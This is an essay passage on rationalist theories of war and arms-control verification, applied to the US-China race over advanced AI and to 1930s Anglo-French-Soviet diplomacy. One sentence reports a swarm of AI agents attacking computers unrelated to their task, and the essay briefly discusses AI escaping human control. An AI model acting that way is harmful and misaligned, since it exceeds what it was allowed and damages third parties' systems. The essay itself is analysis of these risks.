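Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, began with a similar puzzle. War is costly, so two rational states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail is a commitment problem, in which a state would have an incentive to break the settlement later and no higher authority could stop it.

To illustrate his argument with numbers, suppose A is rising, B is declining, and they dispute a territory that yields 1 a year. Each year counts for 90% as much as the one before, so the territory is worth 10 in total. B would win a war this year with probability 0.7, but from next year its chance drops permanently to 0.2. The winner keeps the territory, and each side loses 1 by fighting. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to B.

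If B waits, a war next year will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to it, so A will have no reason to offer it more than that. Even if A gives B all of this year's income, B can expect only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 from waiting, so it attacks.

Both states would do better than war if B received 65% of the income every year. That arrangement would be worth 6.5 to B and 3.5 to A, while a war now would be worth 6 to B and 2 to A. But B knows that A will demand more once A is stronger, and A has no way to commit itself not to.

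In this example, B fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept as the weaker party. It does not expect A to attack it later, and neither state misunderstands the other or objects to its regime.

Fearon's historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders risked a general war partly because they feared Russia's growing military power. Germany and Russia were both conservative monarchies, so differences in ideology explain little of that fear. But ideas did matter to Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, because a stronger Russia could encourage Slavic nationalism inside the empire.

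The same problem can affect a safety agreement that itself shifts power. Powell (2006) finds this problem in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. A pause in AI development would create the same problem if one side expected to emerge from it much stronger. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligent AI and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

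A rising state can sometimes escape the problem by giving away or limiting part of its new strength. Shared values might also help, if B believed that a like-minded A would not press its advantage. Fearon excludes that possibility by assuming that A takes whatever it can get. He proves that a deal can fail without distrust of a regime, but not that values make no difference.

### The inspection trade-off

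*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully explain why arms control is rare. A state can prove that it is keeping its promises by allowing inspections, and if these were thorough enough, neither side would need to trust the other. A full explanation must also account for why states so often refuse inspections.

In their model, B may build weapons and A tries to monitor it. Without a deal, B arms because greater strength would win it better terms, and A may respond by arming too or by going to war. They could avoid both outcomes if B agreed not to arm and A gave it better terms in exchange.

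B will keep this bargain only if A is likely to catch it cheating. In a simplified version with invented numbers, B gains 3 if it cheats undetected and loses 1 if A detects the cheating. B then keeps the bargain when d, the probability of detection, satisfies d ≥ 3(1 − d), so d must be at least 0.75. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is higher if B could arm quickly or if the new weapons would greatly change the balance of power.

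Spies and satellites may be enough to reach the minimum. If they aren't, B has to give A some access, for instance by admitting inspectors. If inspectors learned nothing except whether B was cheating, B could safely accept as many as A wanted, so a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

But an inspector who searches a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Suppose the deal is worth 2 to A, and the information from inspections makes an attack on B worth 2.5d to A, where d is the chance that inspections catch B. A keeps the deal only if 2.5d ≤ 2, so d can be at most 0.8, which is the security requirement. Inspections that give A a 75–80% chance of catching B satisfy both sides.

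If inspections revealed more, so that an attack was worth 4d, the maximum would fall to 0.5. Any inspections strict enough to stop B from cheating would then also tempt A to attack. B would refuse them even if it did not intend to cheat, so there would be no deal.

The severity of the trade-off between verification and secrecy depends on what the parties want to limit and what other secrets are nearby. Plants that produce nuclear material for bombs are large, few and slow, so inspectors can monitor them without seeing much else. Turning the material into weapons is quick, small-scale work that a state could do at many military bases, and checking for it would expose far more. The trade-off is also worse in a closed country, where the government has more to hide and the army may run the sites.

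Civilian uses also make monitoring harder, and almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*. AI is hard to monitor because a data centre's exterior reveals little about which models it is training. This lends some support to David Sacks's complaint that Washington cannot verify Chinese promises. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the related argument that rivals can share safety technology more easily when the transfer doesn't reveal secrets.

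### Enemies that agree and friends that do not

If this view is right, ideological enemies should reach agreements when compliance is easy to verify, and friends should fail to reach them when it is hard. A theory based on values predicts neither, although Haas would allow for some deals between enemies under strong enough pressure.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear forces in 1972, although they were still enemies with opposed ideologies. Coe and Vaynman compare the SALT I talks, which produced that agreement, with similar talks on a nuclear freeze in 1964, which failed. They attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without inspections. The Soviet Union had also nearly caught up with the United States in missiles by 1972, so a limit suited it better. An article in War on the Rocks, which covers a broader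 range of cases, also concludes that arms control is possible in tense times as well as in better ones.

Later talks on intermediate-range missiles are more ambiguous. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them reliably. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections at any time and place. Moscow rejected the demand, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections either. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited inspections. At the one production site that Americans monitored, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

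The Soviet leadership had also changed when Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and Haas could argue that Gorbachev's reforms reduced the ideological distance. Coe and Vaynman emphasise that the new leadership concluded that the military objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. Security objections can therefore be a cover for other motives. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader, can itself make arms control possible.

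The best evidence about friendly states comes from the years between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. They could not agree on limits for air and land forces. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and conscription allowed armies to expand quickly, so only intrusive inspections would have worked, which France wanted but Britain refused.

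Cabinet papers show that in 1932 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The following year its political head spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers feared that France, a fellow democracy, would realise that Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany was worth very little.

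These documents were private, so they are better evidence of motive than speeches, although the Admiralty had its own reasons to dislike inspectors. The case shows a government refusing verification partly because of what a friendly country would learn. It does not isolate the effect of friendship, because any agreement would also have covered Germany, the country France most wanted to inspect.

Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to reach arms control agreements with each other more easily, because a free press and civilian ownership make them easier to monitor from outside. Values theorists expect the same result for a different reason. A high rate of agreement between rival democracies would therefore not show which explanation was right.

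### Whether intentions bring ideology back in

Walt lists aggressive intentions as one of four sources of threat, but leaders can't observe intentions directly. If they infer a rival's intentions from its ideology, then ideology helps decide whom they balance against, and Walt's theory includes much of what Haas claims. Walt's account of the Cold War is open to this objection because, according to Slantchev, he argued that Soviet support for world revolution made Moscow's intentions more aggressive and alienated potential allies.

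A realist can reply that leaders also judge intentions by conduct, and that the other sources of threat can change while ideology stays the same, as they did when Nasser grew stronger. The commitment problem and the inspection trade-off don't depend on doubts about a rival's character. Fearon's commitment problem arises even between two states that understand each other perfectly, and in Coe and Vaynman's model, whether a state wants to expand doesn't matter if monitoring is good enough. This reply implies that ideology should matter most when monitoring is poor and leaders have to guess a rival's intentions.

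Iraq complicates the reply. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but he went on obstructing inspectors. They wanted to search his palaces and the security office responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

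The inspectors' findings were dangerous to Saddam only because Washington wanted to remove him. If it wanted him gone because of the kind of regime he ran, values helped make verification impossible. Coe and Vaynman attribute American policy largely to Saddam's pursuit of weapons, and an earlier episode supports them. During the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88, the United States cooperated with the same dictator against Iran. *Strange Bedfellows* (Resnick 2010) calls this an alliance of convenience.

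## Whether a rival's form of government is a good reason to hold back

A government's refusal to cooperate with a rival can be right or wrong, whether the motive is dislike of the rival's regime or pure strategy. What states ought to do is therefore a separate question from what they do, and it has become disputed in AI policy because some prominent people openly argue that China's form of government is a reason to keep it behind.

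### The case for building a lead first

Anthropic set out the argument in May 2026, in a paper that imagines two outcomes of the rivalry between the United States and China. The case in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) has four main premises:

1. Powerful AI would let an authoritarian state repress people on a far greater scale. Such states have always depended on human enforcers, and AI could remove that limit. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to watch ethnic minorities.
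2. Powerful AI would shift the military balance, and quickly. Anthropic expects a government to put a new capability into the field within weeks. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, the Communist Party would have had first access to it.
3. A close race weakens safety. Companies would release models sooner and with fewer checks, and governments would avoid regulating them for fear of falling behind.
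4. Talks about safety go best when the United States has a large lead, because it then has more influence over what other countries do.

Anthropic concludes that the United States and its allies should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do this, they would tighten controls on advanced chips and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones.

The premises about repression and military power depend on China's form of government, but those about close races and bargaining would apply to any strong competitor, including a democracy. A reader could therefore reject everything Anthropic says about the Communist Party and still want an American lead.

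None of this is a refusal to cooperate. Anthropic says it supports dialogue with Chinese experts on AI safety, and its chief executive has proposed a route to an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) sets out three steps for slowing AI development. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He says the steps need not come strictly in order. Aditya Sinha writes in *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, that the step involving China has four levels, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

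Amodei wants American companies to have a lead over Chinese projects partly so that they have time for extra safety work. If they are seven months ahead, they can spend up to seven months on it before the Chinese projects overtake them.

Nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be and getting no clear answer. She quotes Amodei's view that the lead should be "as large as possible". Anthropic estimates that the United States could achieve a lead of 12 to 24 months, but does not say that restrictions should end at that point. Without a threshold, a policy of getting ahead first could delay an agreement indefinitely, which would have the same effect as refusing one.

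Amodei's sequel, published in November 2026, partly answers this worry. According to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei thinks the United States already has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to restrain China. So he doesn't make caution at home wait for a larger lead. He still wants to widen the lead, and asks Congress to pass three bills, including one on chip security.

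Someone can believe that democracies and autocracies are in a long contest without accepting Anthropic's conclusions. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, wrote a book called *Autocrats vs. Democrats*. But in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, he argues for some contact between American and Chinese AI researchers, because he thinks two wholly separate blocs would be worse for the world.

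### The case for a truce

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the closer a contest for powerful military technology is, the more sense a truce makes. They therefore saw the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a strong reasoning model in January 2025 as a reason for the United States and China to cooperate, while many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder.

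One analogy compares the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run if the opponent has ten miles to go, but two runners who start side by side should cancel the race if they can.

Suppose, for illustration, that dominating the other country is worth 50 to each government, being dominated is worth −100, and a truce that leaves neither dominant is worth 0. If the United States wins the race with probability q, racing is worth 50q − 100(1 − q), or 150q − 100, to the United States. China wins with probability 1 − q, so replacing q with 1 − q in the formula gives the value of racing to China.

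| US chance of winning | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −25 | −25 |
| 80% | 20 | −70 |
| 95% | 42.5 | −92.5 |

In an even race both governments prefer the truce. Once the American chance of winning passes two-thirds, Washington prefers to race.

The example implies that the more a government dreads living under its rival's dominance, the more it should want to call off an even race. If the rival were a friendly democracy, and the United States would lose only 20 by coming second, an even race would be worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 20 = 15, and Washington would run it.

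The case for a truce depends on how likely it is to hold. If China might cheat and win, leaving the United States with a payoff of −100, a truce is still better than an even race as long as the chance of successful cheating is below 25%. The worse a country thinks a rival's victory would be, the more it risks by stopping alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models an AI race with and without an agreement, argues that restraint by one country exposes it to an advancing rival, but that a mutual agreement is worth having because the rival has the same fear.

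Goldstein and Salib allow one exception, which they call momentum. If each further step ahead is worth more than the last, a country that is already winning has good reason to race harder. They thought this model would fit if advanced AI began to speed up economic or military growth and the gains were used to build still better AI. Amodei reports in his September essay that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. That makes the exception more relevant now than when Goldstein and Salib wrote.

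ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States in AI. How much this gap matters depends on what a country can do with half a year's lead.

Jeffrey Ding thinks being a few months ahead in AI models matters much less than Anthropic claims. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, he argues that new general-purpose technologies take a long time to spread. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. His argument assumes that AI will follow the same pattern. Ding wrote in the spring of 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei describes, and he may underrate how quickly AI can now improve. But armies would still have to reorganise to use better models, so his point about adoption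 could hold even if models improve faster. Cyberattacks are the most likely exception, since a government can launch them without new factories or much retraining.

Goldstein and Salib think the best form of cooperation would be a joint US-Chinese laboratory at the frontier of AI, with shared control and shared profits. Both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would have a brief advantage to exploit or a reason to attack before the other got ahead. This would answer Anthropic's worry about the military balance, but not its worry about repression. A truce between the two countries would not protect Chinese citizens from their own government, and a joint laboratory would give that government better tools for repression.

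### What a form of government is evidence of

A rival's form of government could justify holding back if it showed that the government would break its promises or misuse the power it gained.

A government's form is weak evidence of whether it will keep its promises. Goldstein and Salib point to New START, under which the United States and Russia verified large cuts in their nuclear forces until the arrangements broke down after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia's authoritarian government let inspectors in for years and then stopped. Democracies also break off agreements, as the United States did when it left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after a change of president. A closed government is harder to monitor, but better verification could solve that problem without a change of regime. Amodei takes a similar line in his essay, where his stated worry about coordinating with authoritarian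 governments is whether anyone can verify that they comply.

Anthropic's case is mostly about misuse of power, and a government's record is more useful for judging that risk. A state that already tracks an ethnic minority with cameras would probably use better tools for the same purpose. But repression at home does not establish that a state would seek domination abroad. Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* discusses the counterargument that countries tend to become aggressive once they are rich and well armed, however passive they were before. If that is right, anyone's monopoly on advanced AI would be dangerous, including China's, and the form of government would matter less than the monopoly.

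Amodei doesn't assume democracies are safe. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises a January 2026 essay in which he calls AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda illegitimate when a democracy directs them at its own people. He wants new laws against them, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, because existing protections may not be enough. On this account, democracies differ from autocracies because their citizens have some means of demanding such laws.

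Some people also fear that Chinese values will spread through Chinese products. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, said in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that if China dominated the world's AI, its models would carry the Communist Party's characteristics. Ding doubts that technology transmits politics so reliably. Many Americans once expected the internet to make China and Russia democratic, but it didn't.

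If Anthropic is right about how Beijing would use more power, that counts against cooperation only where cooperation would give Beijing more power, as advanced chips or a joint laboratory would. Neither a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons nor an agreement to warn each other about runaway systems would help either government watch its citizens or win a war. The objection is therefore strong against some of the safety measures in the table near the start and very weak against others. Amodei's ladder of four levels partly reflects this, because it begins with a measure that gives neither side an advantage.

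### How an American lead looks from Beijing

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. The second state responds in kind, and both can end up in more danger although neither wanted to attack. In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Jervis argued that the problem is worst when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

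It is often hard to tell whether an AI capability will be used for defense or attack. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview through a project called Glasswing. With the model's help, the developers of the Firefox web browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst, whom Anthropic quotes, wrote that his own side was still sharpening its swords while the other had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". His alarm was reasonable, because the model that helped Americans repair software could also find weaknesses to attack.

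Chinese officials might not relax even if they knew American intentions, so the rivalry may not be a pure security dilemma. In his January essay, Amodei argued that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and should use better AI to win the information war. He was writing as the head of a company and not for the US government, but an official in Beijing who read the essay could still conclude that an American lead would threaten the Party's hold on power as well as China's security. Haas's idea of regime vulnerability predicts that governments are especially reluctant to cooperate when their hold on power is threatened.

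In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he argues that an overwhelming American lead could push Beijing to attack pre-emptively while it still had the chance. He cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI projects, before the advantage became permanent. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, with China as the declining power. Washington might sincerely intend to use a 24-month lead only for safety, but it could not bind itself in advance to do so.

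Chinese commentators make much the same case as Anthropic in reverse. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (September 2026) relayed interviews from the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade dismissed the call for a slowdown as a face-saving story for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Ma thought that officials who opposed any slowdown also wanted to preserve American dominance. Ma thus treats both support for a slowdown and opposition to one as proof of the same motive, which weakens the argument by making it hard to refute. Both outlets are state-owned, so the interviews are better evidence of what Beijing is happy to have published than of what Chinese experts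 think privately.

The state newspaper China Daily took a similar position but was more open to cooperation. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the newspaper's complaint that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". China Daily still wanted the two countries to work together on risks that neither could manage alone.

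Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, gave a less official view in a personal blog post that spread widely that month. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu asks readers to guess what society would look like if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever, and says he trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to supply it to everyone openly and cheaply. His distrust is directed more at private companies than at the American system of government. He expects AI to take over the part of his job he loves, but he keeps working on it because other companies' models would improve even if he slacked off. He feels he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". American developers who cite China give the same reason for continuing their work.

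Anthropic could still be right despite these arguments. Elections, courts and a free press may make American power safer than Chinese power, and an impartial observer could prefer an American lead for that reason. But Chinese leaders are not impartial, so this argument gives them no reason to accept an American lead.

The language used to justify holding back may itself make cooperation harder. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci concedes that Amodei's case for export controls may be sound, but thinks it unrealistic to call China authoritarian and a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate. Such language probably affects public opinion more than it affects negotiators, since American and Soviet leaders said worse things about each other and still signed treaties.

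### Whether a lead makes the weaker side agree

Anthropic's claim that talks go best from a large lead has some support. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also want to extend the American lead, to gain time and negotiating leverage. Their case depends much less than Anthropic's on objections to the Chinese regime, and they pair it with work on verification technology for parties that distrust each other.

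In the footrace example, an American lead might work as leverage because it gives China more to gain from a truce. As the American chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, the value of racing to China falls from −25 to −70. But racing is then worth 20 to the United States, so it no longer wants a truce on equal terms.

The stronger side is then likely to demand terms that preserve its lead. If China valued permanent second place at −80, it would reject such a deal and keep racing, which it values at −70. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten China with throttling to obtain a mutual deal.

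If throttling raised the American chance of winning to 95% in the example, racing would be worth −92.5 to China. China would then prefer even an unattractive deal to racing, and would prefer a mutual deal, worth 0, to either.

Anthropic could thus favour some of the same restrictions as Goldstein and Salib, but for different purposes. Anthropic sees them mainly as a way to get and keep a lead, although it also expects the lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance. Goldstein and Salib would use the threat of restrictions to get a deal, which works only if Beijing can avoid the restrictions by agreeing. If Beijing expects the United States to restrict chips regardless, it has nothing to gain by slowing down. An American government that followed Goldstein and Salib's advice would therefore have to say in advance which restrictions it would drop, and be willing to drop them.

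The threat has another weakness. At 95%, racing is worth 42.5 to the United States, so a U.S. government that cared only about winning would be tempted to carry out the threat and abandon the deal. The more effective throttling is, the harder it is to believe that the United States would give it up.

Formal models of AI races offer little support for the idea that a follower gives in. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies a strategy in which the company that is behind always races. The leader races until its capabilities are a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. When the two are level, both pause, unless their capabilities are already too far ahead of safety. The model is about companies, though the paper suggests that its results may also apply to the United States and China. The model supports Amodei's view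 that a leader can wait, and Goldstein and Salib's view that mutual restraint is easier between equals.

An experiment suggests the same. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step a round, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had often chosen the unsafe option was more likely to suffer a setback and lose everything. Players who were behind had stronger incentives to take risks, and those who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often. However, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment leaves out the main reason for safety cooperation. A follower might behave differently if it knew that its own accident would also harm the leader, or that the leader's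 would harm it.

Amodei cites the 1972 SALT agreement as a model for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. The United States and the Soviet Union reached that agreement only after the Soviets had nearly caught up in missiles, which weakly supports the same conclusion, though better satellites had also made compliance easier to verify. Sinha objects that nobody can measure from outside how fast an AI system is improving itself.

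### When the danger harms both sides

The premises about repression and war depend on somebody controlling the AI. If a system escapes control, it matters much less which government built it. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that it will remain under the state's control.

Amodei's answer, in a passage that Bauschard quotes, is that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that they could dominate democracies militarily even if they avoided those risks. So his worry about loss of control is that a Chinese project in the lead would be less careful. Anthropic supports this with figures on how few Chinese companies publish safety tests. But companies' behavior is not the same as their country's form of government, and it could change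 without a change of regime.

If Chinese developers are less careful, the United States has a reason to help them take more care. *Agreements Have a Clock* treats a follower that takes no part in a slowdown as a separate source of global catastrophe. It assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's full-speed rate. Under that assumption, a leader could pause, do everything right and still suffer from an accident in the follower's country once the follower's models become dangerous enough.

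A lead has some value even here, because restricting chips delays the day when a careless follower reaches dangerous capabilities, and the leader can use the delay to develop safety methods and then share them. Withholding chips is therefore consistent with sharing safety techniques, as long as the techniques don't themselves make models much more capable. However, Ding points out that some proposals for verifying an AI agreement rely on mechanisms built into the chips, and tighter chip controls would make that kind of cooperation harder. He allows that the controls might still be worthwhile.

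A shared danger also changes the calculation for the side that is winning. Suppose the race has a 20% chance of ending in a loss of control, which is worth −200 to each country. If the United States otherwise has an 80% chance of winning, racing is now worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 200 = −24 to it, instead of 20. Even with a 95% chance of winning, racing is worth −6. A government that believed these numbers would want a truce however far ahead it was, and Goldstein and Salib's argument would no longer depend on a close race.

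*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) analyses a race with four variables: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, and uncertainty about the technology. In its analysis, the cost of losing control can exceed the value of winning. Sinha's column describes four possible outcomes: both countries pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it.

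Sinha thinks Amodei's essay assumes the last of these and tries to prevent it with export controls. But in the model, the sprint ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when its supply of chips falls. By Sinha's count, Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. The model depends on its assumptions, and a country with too few chips can't sprint very fast whatever it believes. Still, the model suggests that Chinese beliefs about the danger matter, and holding back could weaken them. If Chinese readers take American warnings about AI as a trick to contain them, evidence of danger will persuade fewer of them when it comes from an American company that also campaigns to slow China.

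Fear of a rival's regime can also increase the danger to both sides. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The worse the rival's victory looks, the larger the risk that seems justified. In an even race against a human rival, this fear favours a truce, but a government that doubts it can get one may take the risk instead.

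Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that close races put pressure on safety. A lead over China would not remove that pressure, because American companies also race each other. The United States was ahead when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, an incident that helped convince Amodei of the need to slow down. Ding doubts that a large national lead necessarily produces safer results. He cites a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which extra competitors increase the danger at low levels of capability but can reduce it at high ones. That finding is about the number of competitors, not the size of the leader's advantage, so it supports him only indirectly.

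Governments do not necessarily act on these arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) observes that every major player says it supports responsible AI, but that belief in a race leads to deregulation at home and weak engagement abroad. The US government also does not always treat China's system of government as the obstacle to cooperation. Before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that Washington was not trying to change how China governs, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi to weigh tariff cuts on $30 billion of imports* (2026). He was talking about trade, however, and the export controls on sensitive technology stayed in place.

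The United States may also have more freedom to be careful than either camp assumes. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap, if they could not follow American ones by copying methods and learning from released models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow and would probably slow down too. On that estimate, Washington could regulate American companies without first gaining a larger lead or signing an agreement with Beijing. It would still need China's help with accidents in Chinese laboratories. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues for this reason that governance of such risks must extend beyond a democratic alliance, and that verification has to work between rivals who don't trust each other.

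## Britain, France and the Soviet Union before the Second World War

In the 1930s Britain and France needed Soviet help against Nazi Germany and failed to get it. Many historians blame ideology, noting that the conservatives who dominated politics in London, and had great influence in Paris, hated communism. The case is unusually well documented. All three governments' archives are now at least partly open, so we can compare leaders' public statements with their private writings.

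### From the 1935 pact to the Nazi-Soviet pact

France and the Soviet Union signed a pact of mutual assistance in May 1935. Louis Barthou, a conservative, had worked for it as French foreign minister until his death in 1934. He had led the opposition to any understanding with Moscow at the Genoa conference in 1922, but Hitler's rise made him want Russia as an ally again. The two countries never added a military agreement to the pact, even under the Popular Front, the left-wing coalition that came to power in France in 1936.

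At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Germany take the border regions of Czechoslovakia. France and the Soviet Union both had treaties with the Czechs, but the other powers did not invite Moscow to the conference. German troops occupied Prague in March 1939, and on 31 March Britain promised to help Poland if Germany attacked it.

According to Hucker's *Public Opinion, the Press, and the Failed Anglo-Franco-Soviet Negotiations of 1939*, Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, proposed a political and military alliance with Britain and France on 18 April. Stalin replaced him with Vyacheslav Molotov in early May. Britain rejected the Soviet proposal on 13 May, then accepted the idea of a three-way pact on 24 May. The talks stalled over the Baltic states, and British and French military missions reached Moscow only in August. On 23 August the Soviet Union and Germany signed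 a non-aggression pact with a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. Hitler invaded Poland nine days later.

### Fear of communism at home

In *Frenemies*, Haas calls the case of Britain, France and the Soviet Union "an unrealized frenemy alliance". On his theory, conservatives who feared revolution at home would avoid allying with the Soviet Union even when they feared Germany.

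Most of the evidence for this fear comes from France, where the Communists had become a mass party and supported the Popular Front in parliament. The New York Review of Books quotes nationalist deputies who responded to the Popular Front's leader, the socialist Léon Blum, by declaring that "only Hitler can save France from the Left". After Munich, *Le Temps* accused the Communists of wanting an ideological war in Europe and a "social war" in France. In May 1939, *L'Intransigeant* admitted that a Russian pact was diplomatically desirable but warned that it might provoke serious disturbances in France. The paper thought Britain didn't have that problem because communism had no chance there.

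The French objection to the Soviet Union was partly a fear of foreign influence, since the French Communists followed Moscow's line. According to *The Popular Front, A Social and Political Tragedy*, in New Politics, the Communists proposed the Popular Front in 1934, the Nazi-Soviet pact ended it in 1939, and they returned to it in 1941 after Germany attacked the Soviet Union. A French patriot with no strong views on private property could reasonably distrust such a party. But a Russia without a revolutionary ideology would not have had a party like this in France, so the objection still rested on the nature of the Soviet regime.

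In a talk for the British Academy, *The Spectre of War*, the historian Jonathan Haslam describes Britain's leaders as men harmed, "if not traumatised", by the events that followed the Bolshevik revolution. Carley's *Fiasco* (2020) gives examples of how this affected policy. Conservatives pushed the government into breaking off diplomatic relations with Moscow in 1927, and as late as 1936 the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, halted a promising improvement in relations because of communist propaganda.

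The difference between Britain and France fits Haas's argument poorly, however. Communism was a serious force in France and a negligible one in Britain, so regime vulnerability predicts that France would be more reluctant to ally with the Soviet Union, but in 1939 it was more eager. The French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, pressed the British to accept a three-way pact and told them that Moscow would not settle for less. Geography explains this difference better, because France shared a border with Germany and Britain had the Channel. Fear of revolution is more useful for explaining who within France opposed the alliance.

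### Leaving the war to others

The best-known rival explanation is buck-passing. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, reject the claim that ideological distrust kept France and the Soviet Union apart, citing France's alliance with tsarist Russia before the First World War.

In their account, leaders acted differently in 1914 and 1939 because they held different beliefs about war. Before 1914 most of them expected attacks to succeed quickly. If an ally could fall within weeks, its partners had to help at once, so Russia rushed into East Prussia in August 1914 before its army was ready. The survivors of trench warfare concluded that defence was stronger. By the late 1930s governments thought they could stand aside while others fought and join in later if necessary.

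Ideology can change the result of this reasoning, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a government loses 4 by helping a threatened country, and its help is certain to save that country. If the government stands aside and the country falls, it loses 10. Let h be the probability that the country can hold out alone. Standing aside has an expected loss of 10(1 − h), so it is the better choice if h is above 0.6. If dislike of the other country's regime adds 2 to the loss from helping, standing aside is better if h is above 0.4.

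| Chance that the country holds out alone | Liked partner | Disliked partner |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Help | Help |
| 50% | Help | Stand aside |
| 90% | Stand aside | Stand aside |

Ideology changes the decision only in the middle row. Christensen and Snyder in effect place 1914 in the top row and 1939 in the bottom row.

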